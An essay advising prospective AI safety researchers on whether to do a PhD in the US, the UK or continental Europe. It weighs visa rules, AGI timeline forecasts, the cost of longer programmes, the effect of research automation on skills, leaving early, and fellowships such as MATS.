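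### Working in the US after the degree

In 2024 a commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* wrote that studying in the US was one of the easiest ways for junior people, or those with an unusual work history, to get long-term permission to work there. The commenter added that it was also far cheaper than almost any alternative if somebody else paid for the PhD.

A US PhD doesn't give foreign graduates long-term permission to work in the country. Graduates on the usual student visa can work for one year, and those in science and technology can extend this by two. After that, most need an H-1B, a work visa that an employer must request. Companies compete for 85,000 a year in a lottery, with 20,000 reserved for people with a US master's or doctorate. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap. Unlike a British PhD, a US one therefore gives graduates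 three years to find an employer and better odds in the lottery.

This advantage grew in 2025, after President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions in September. The immigration service explained a month later that the charge didn't apply to students who changed status inside the US. An American employer could therefore hire a Berkeley graduate without the charge, but would have to pay it for an Oxford graduate living in the UK. The order was due to lapse after a year unless the president renewed it.

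Other changes made it harder to become a student. In June 2025 the president barred or restricted entry for nationals of 19 countries, and roughly doubled the list that December. The government also stopped scheduling student visa interviews for several weeks in mid-2025. In August it proposed to admit students for no more than four years at a time, which would force most PhD students to apply for an extension.

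The commenter's claim still looks right for someone who can get a student visa, at least compared with being hired from abroad. It fails for nationals of the banned countries, who can't get one. People with strong publication records may not need an American degree to work in the US, since the O-1 visa for "extraordinary ability" and some routes to a green card are open to them wherever they studied. A student who starts in 2027, finishes in 2032 or 2033 and then works for three years on the student visa won't need an H-1B until 2035 or 2036. The US will have held at least two presidential elections by then, so today's rules are a weak reason to choose a six-year programme.

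### Working in the UK or Europe after the degree

The UK lets PhD graduates stay for three years on a Graduate visa, without a job offer or a sponsor. That is as long as the American work period, and the visa doesn't tie them to an employer. People with other degrees who apply from 1 January 2027 will get 18 months instead of two years, but PhD graduates will still get three years.

Staying longer in the UK has become harder. In July 2025 the government raised the general salary threshold for its Skilled Worker visa to £41,700, with lower thresholds for some recent graduates and PhD holders. It has also proposed doubling the usual wait for permanent residence from five years to ten. A safety researcher at a company should easily meet the general threshold, but a postdoctoral researcher or someone at a small non-profit might need to qualify under a lower one.

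International students must also study full-time on a student visa. York warns that some need security clearance, in the form of an Academic Technology Approval Scheme certificate, before they can start. Applicants comparing offers should allow time for this.

EU citizens can study and work anywhere in the EU without a visa, which is a strong reason for them to consider a continental PhD. Most EU countries must give graduates from outside the EU at least nine months to look for work, and Germany gives them 18. Switzerland allows only six months, so a student from outside Europe at ETH Zurich needs to start looking for a job well before handing in the thesis.

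## What short AI timelines change

A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will finish between 2030 and 2033, with British students at the early end and American students at the late end. How much that gap matters depends on AI timelines, estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most important work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). If AGI arrives in 2045, two extra years of study make little difference to a career in AI safety. If it arrives in 2032, the British graduate will have had a year or two to use the training, while the American may still be writing the thesis.

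### Five years, ten years or fifteen

In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith attributed most of the disagreement about PhDs to differing views on how well they train research taste, and much of the rest to timelines. If AGI was five years away, PhDs didn't look good, because students probably wouldn't do useful work before it arrived. This was less of a problem if AGI was fifteen years away.

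Gleave, Ortega and McGowan estimated in 2024 that becoming a research lead typically takes about five years. That would leave five years to contribute if AGI was ten years away, and none if it was five. Their estimate covers learning the skills by any route, so someone who finishes a British PhD in three years may need another two in a job before leading research well. If so, the British route saves less time than the difference in graduation dates, though the graduate earns more during those two years than a PhD student would and perhaps works closer to the most advanced models.

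Others give timelines less weight. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) suggests that people instead ask how well they suit a particular PhD. Lawsen was then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Its *AI safety technical research* uses the same reasoning, that people suit some roles so much better than others that choosing well usually gains more than a delay loses. One commenter on Lawsen's post replied that shorter timelines should still raise the standard of fit that justifies a PhD.

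The argument from fit works best for someone choosing between a PhD and an engineering job, which suit quite different people, and is weaker for someone choosing between two PhDs in the same subject. An applicant with equally good supervisors in Berkeley and Cambridge would probably suit both programmes, so timelines could reasonably decide between them. 80,000 Hours was also thinking of transformative AI by the end of the 2030s, which would leave even someone who took a long time to finish a US PhD several years to work.

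### How much a delay costs

In early 2023, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was July 2027. Lawsen cited this forecast but warned against treating the median as the date AGI would arrive, because the same forecast gave only a 7% chance of arrival in 2027 and an 11% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2050. It also gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years after the forecast.

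Suppose work done after AGI arrives is worthless. Someone who starts work immediately has a 91% chance of being in time, and someone who waits six years has a 41% chance. The delay keeps 45% (41/91) of the career's value, so it is worthwhile only if it makes the later work at least about 2.2 times (91/41) as valuable.

Lawsen didn't trust the forecast and thought people should spread their probabilities more widely, which makes planning for a single date even less sensible. Lawsen accepted that a wider spread could also put more weight on very early dates.

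A commenter objected that the calculation treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. The number of people in AI safety was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and might still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger came, so each extra person would add less over time. The commenter estimated that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years. Research also has to happen in order, so 100 people working for one year won't get nearly as far as ten people working for ten years.

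Lawsen agreed that the model should include the effect but thought it also omitted others that favour doing a PhD. People who work shortly before AGI will know much more about what it looks like. Research leads may become more useful as the field grows, because newcomers need direction. A PhD also replaces the most junior years of a career, when people contribute least.

### Two more years in the US

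The same method can compare countries. The yearly chances of AGI in this table are illustrative. At 20% a year, the chance of two more years without AGI is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so a student who finishes two years later keeps 64% of the value. The last column is for students who need a one-year master's before a British PhD, which cuts the gap to one year.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Value kept by finishing two years later | How much more valuable later work must be | The same for a one-year gap |
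|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.23 times | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 64% | 1.56 times | 1.25 times |
| 30% | 49% | 2.04 times | 1.43 times |

At 10%, a somewhat better supervisor or group in the US could make up for the delay. At 30%, the American programme would have to double the value of the student's later work. That could happen if the student's supervisor in Britain would never read drafts, but it is a lot to expect from broader courses and a more famous university. If the commenter is right about the field's growth, and doing the same work a year earlier makes it 10–20% more valuable, the 20% row rises from 1.56 to between 1.89 and 2.25.

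The table's biggest omission is research during the PhD. Lawsen thought a PhD was usually more like an entry-level research job than more years of school, although the first year or two of an American one could look a lot like school. To see what this does to the figures, suppose that a year of PhD research is worth half a year of later work, that the British PhD takes four years and the American one six, and that the yearly chance of AGI is 20%:

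- If both students do research throughout, the American's later work must be 1.28 times as valuable, down from 1.56, because the two extra years also produce something.
- If courses halve the American's output in the first year, the figure is 1.47.
- If they halve it in the first two years, the figure is 1.62, slightly worse than in the original table.

The years US students spend on courses can therefore cancel out the benefit of the extra research, but they don't have to. Lawsen's example of useful work during a PhD was a paper by Collin Burns, who was then only a second-year student at Berkeley.

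Lawsen pointed out that work may also keep some of its value after AGI arrives. Companies might reach AGI by one definition and still need people to check the systems for years. If so, every figure in the table would move closer to 1, and the choice of country would matter less.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The older debate assumed that AGI was further away. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam gave AGI a 50% chance within 15 years and wondered whether to become an engineer instead of doing a PhD. That is equivalent to a constant annual chance of about 4.5%, so a two-year delay reduces the expected value of the student's work by only 9%. On those timelines, the student could have chosen a country almost entirely for reasons other than programme length.

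Several forecasts now imply a much higher yearly chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites a median arrival date of mid-2030 from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, which works out at about 18% a year from December 2026. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own results on AI research skills into the model, the median moved to late 2028, or about 30% a year. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that their results apply to research at the leading companies and that the recent trend continues.

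Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) in May that some of the forecasters with the best records gave a 10% chance that AI research would become automated in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028, which is about 29% a year. Many forecasters expect automated AI research to lead quickly to AGI, though the two aren't the same.

Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest dates. His three scenarios run from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and he argues that a new graduate has more reason than a senior official to prepare for the later scenarios, because the graduate has much less influence now. An applicant comparing a four-year British PhD with a six-year American one can include this uncertainty in the calculation. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of AGI is equally likely to be 30% or 5% might use the average,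 17.5%, and conclude that the American PhD must make later work 1.47 times as valuable. Working out the two cases separately lowers that to 1.24, because most of the chance of graduating before AGI comes from the slower case, where two more years of study reduce that chance only slightly.

A commenter on Lawsen's post drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that if people in AI safety can achieve more when AGI comes soon, they should put extra effort into that case. Someone who thought short, medium and long timelines equally likely might then want 70% of the field's effort to go to short ones. But this advice is for the field as a whole, and a student with no research experience may be among those left to prepare for long timelines.

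### Which skills keep their value

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 will still be in the first year then, finishing a second rotation at Stanford or preparing the first-year report at Cambridge.

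EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often its agents complete tasks without human help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

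A PhD student who spends most of the week writing code and watching experiments is practising work that agents increasingly do. Very little of what OpenAI's agents produced in the months before September was high-level planning. People at the company still set research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and they had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

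Research taste is the main reason that Rogers-Smith, Chughtai and others gave for doing a PhD, but it may not be safe from automation either. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this skill. They gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, and had a separate coding agent run the experiments they proposed. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a comparable result, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much. The experts had to design experiments without AI help, which a PhD student in 2027 would have.

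Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, picking ones with quick feedback and easily checked results. They didn't test whether a model can find a problem worth solving or notice that a popular safety method rests on a bad assumption. For now, that makes choosing problems the best part of research taste to learn in a PhD.

Neither the US nor the UK guarantees practice in choosing research questions, because a grant can fix a student's topic in either country. A student who spends 18 months designing experiments for someone else's question is doing work similar to what the models in *TasteVal* already do well.

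Advice published for PhD students in 2026 differs on how to respond to short timelines. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports a talk that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, gave at Stanford in June. He thought AGI could arrive within three years and warned that a single prompt to a new model might soon surpass two years of a researcher's work. He advised young researchers to stop treating the path from PhD to permanent professorship as safe, and to choose subjects that benefit as models improve, such as AI safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He also told them to keep doing their own writing, because he sees writing as a form of thinking.

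Isola (2026), who supervises PhD students at MIT, is more optimistic. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, he argues that it takes a person about as long as ever to understand a subject deeply, and that people will want human experts who can check what AI does. To students who worry about starting a five-year project in a changing world, he replies that their job is to find the frontier of knowledge and move with it. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) similarly predicts that governments and companies will value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI and direct it.

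Isola's reply suits an American programme better than a British one. A Cambridge student who starts in 2027 has to show a clear path to a finished thesis by summer 2028, and may find a year later that agents can do most of the work in a week. A Stanford student doesn't have to propose a thesis until spring 2031. But the Cambridge student has a shorter PhD to plan for, and can reduce the risk by choosing a broad question, such as how to tell when a model hides its reasoning, which will probably outlast any one method of checking.

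### Leaving early

One answer to short timelines is to start a PhD and leave if something better comes up. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Chughtai wrote that a PhD doesn't lock anyone in for six years, although leaving might upset the supervisor and make life harder for later applicants interested in safety. Lawsen added that it is easier to leave a PhD than to start one. But this plan only helps if students shorten their timelines while there is still time to switch, rather than when AGI has just arrived.

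*Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by a former student in Germany, is more sceptical about starting one at all. It says that most academic papers have no effect outside academia, and that PhD students are too far from the leading companies to know which safety problems are urgent. It adds that they lack the computing power for some of the most relevant work, though this matters less for interpretability and for designing tests of AI models. A commenter replied that a PhD is the easiest way for someone without research funding to get it.

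Before starting the PhD, the former student planned to review the decision later and be ready to leave. By then the student was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work, so they left, and they think many others should leave too. Other students can easily copy this plan by putting a review date in their calendar. Good times are the first-year review in the UK and, in the US, when the student has earned a master's degree.

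That master's is the main difference between what American and British students get if they leave early. Many American departments award one to PhD students who complete the required courses, usually after about two years. A British student has no courses to count towards a degree, and may have to write a shorter thesis to get a lower research degree. The table compares students who start in autumn 2027 and leave two years later.

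| Where | What the student probably has | Time left to finish |
|---|---|---|
| US | A master's degree, if the courses are complete, and perhaps a first paper | 3–4 years |
| UK | Two years of research; perhaps a lower research degree after a shorter thesis | 1–2 years |
| Continental Europe | Two years of research, often as paid work; usually a master's from before | 1–2 years, often longer in Germany |

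The American student gives up less by leaving, so the longer programme is less risky than its length suggests, at least for someone with the right to stay and work in the country. The British student is close enough to the end that finishing will often be the better choice. Someone who already has a master's gains little from a second one, so the British or continental route is better for them even if they expect to leave, because they spend more of the two years on research.

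### A fellowship first

A short fellowship avoids most of the delay. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026 in Berkeley, London or remotely. It offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. About 75% of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Someone who completes both will have spent 9 to 15 months on safety research, and could be looking for a job before the Stanford student takes the qualifying exam.

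About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, but MATS selects people who already show research potential, and many of them might have found such jobs anyway. Gleave and colleagues thought it takes much longer than a year to become a research lead, but that a year or two of carrying out other people's projects could be a good start, even for someone who planned to do a PhD later.

Recent advice for newcomers also favours starting quickly. *Notes from seeking advice for entering technical AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects suggestions from people at an Oxford conference in September and uses one of them to sum up the rest: "Do things. Ideally with other people." Working with others helps newcomers find out sooner which of their views are wrong. A good fellowship provides collaborators from the first week, while a PhD student in a group with no interest in safety may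 have to look for them elsewhere.

An applicant can apply to both MATS and PhD programmes before choosing between them. Applications for the summer 2026 MATS programme closed on 18 January, so if MATS keeps to that timetable, someone who applies for PhDs in December 2026 will still have several weeks to apply for summer 2027. The 12-week programme would end in August, just before the PhD begins. Chughtai thought that applicants could wait until the start of term to decide whether to take up a PhD place, as long as they were open about this with the supervisor. A fellow who gets the MATS extension could then compare both offers, and could ask the university to hold the place for a year.
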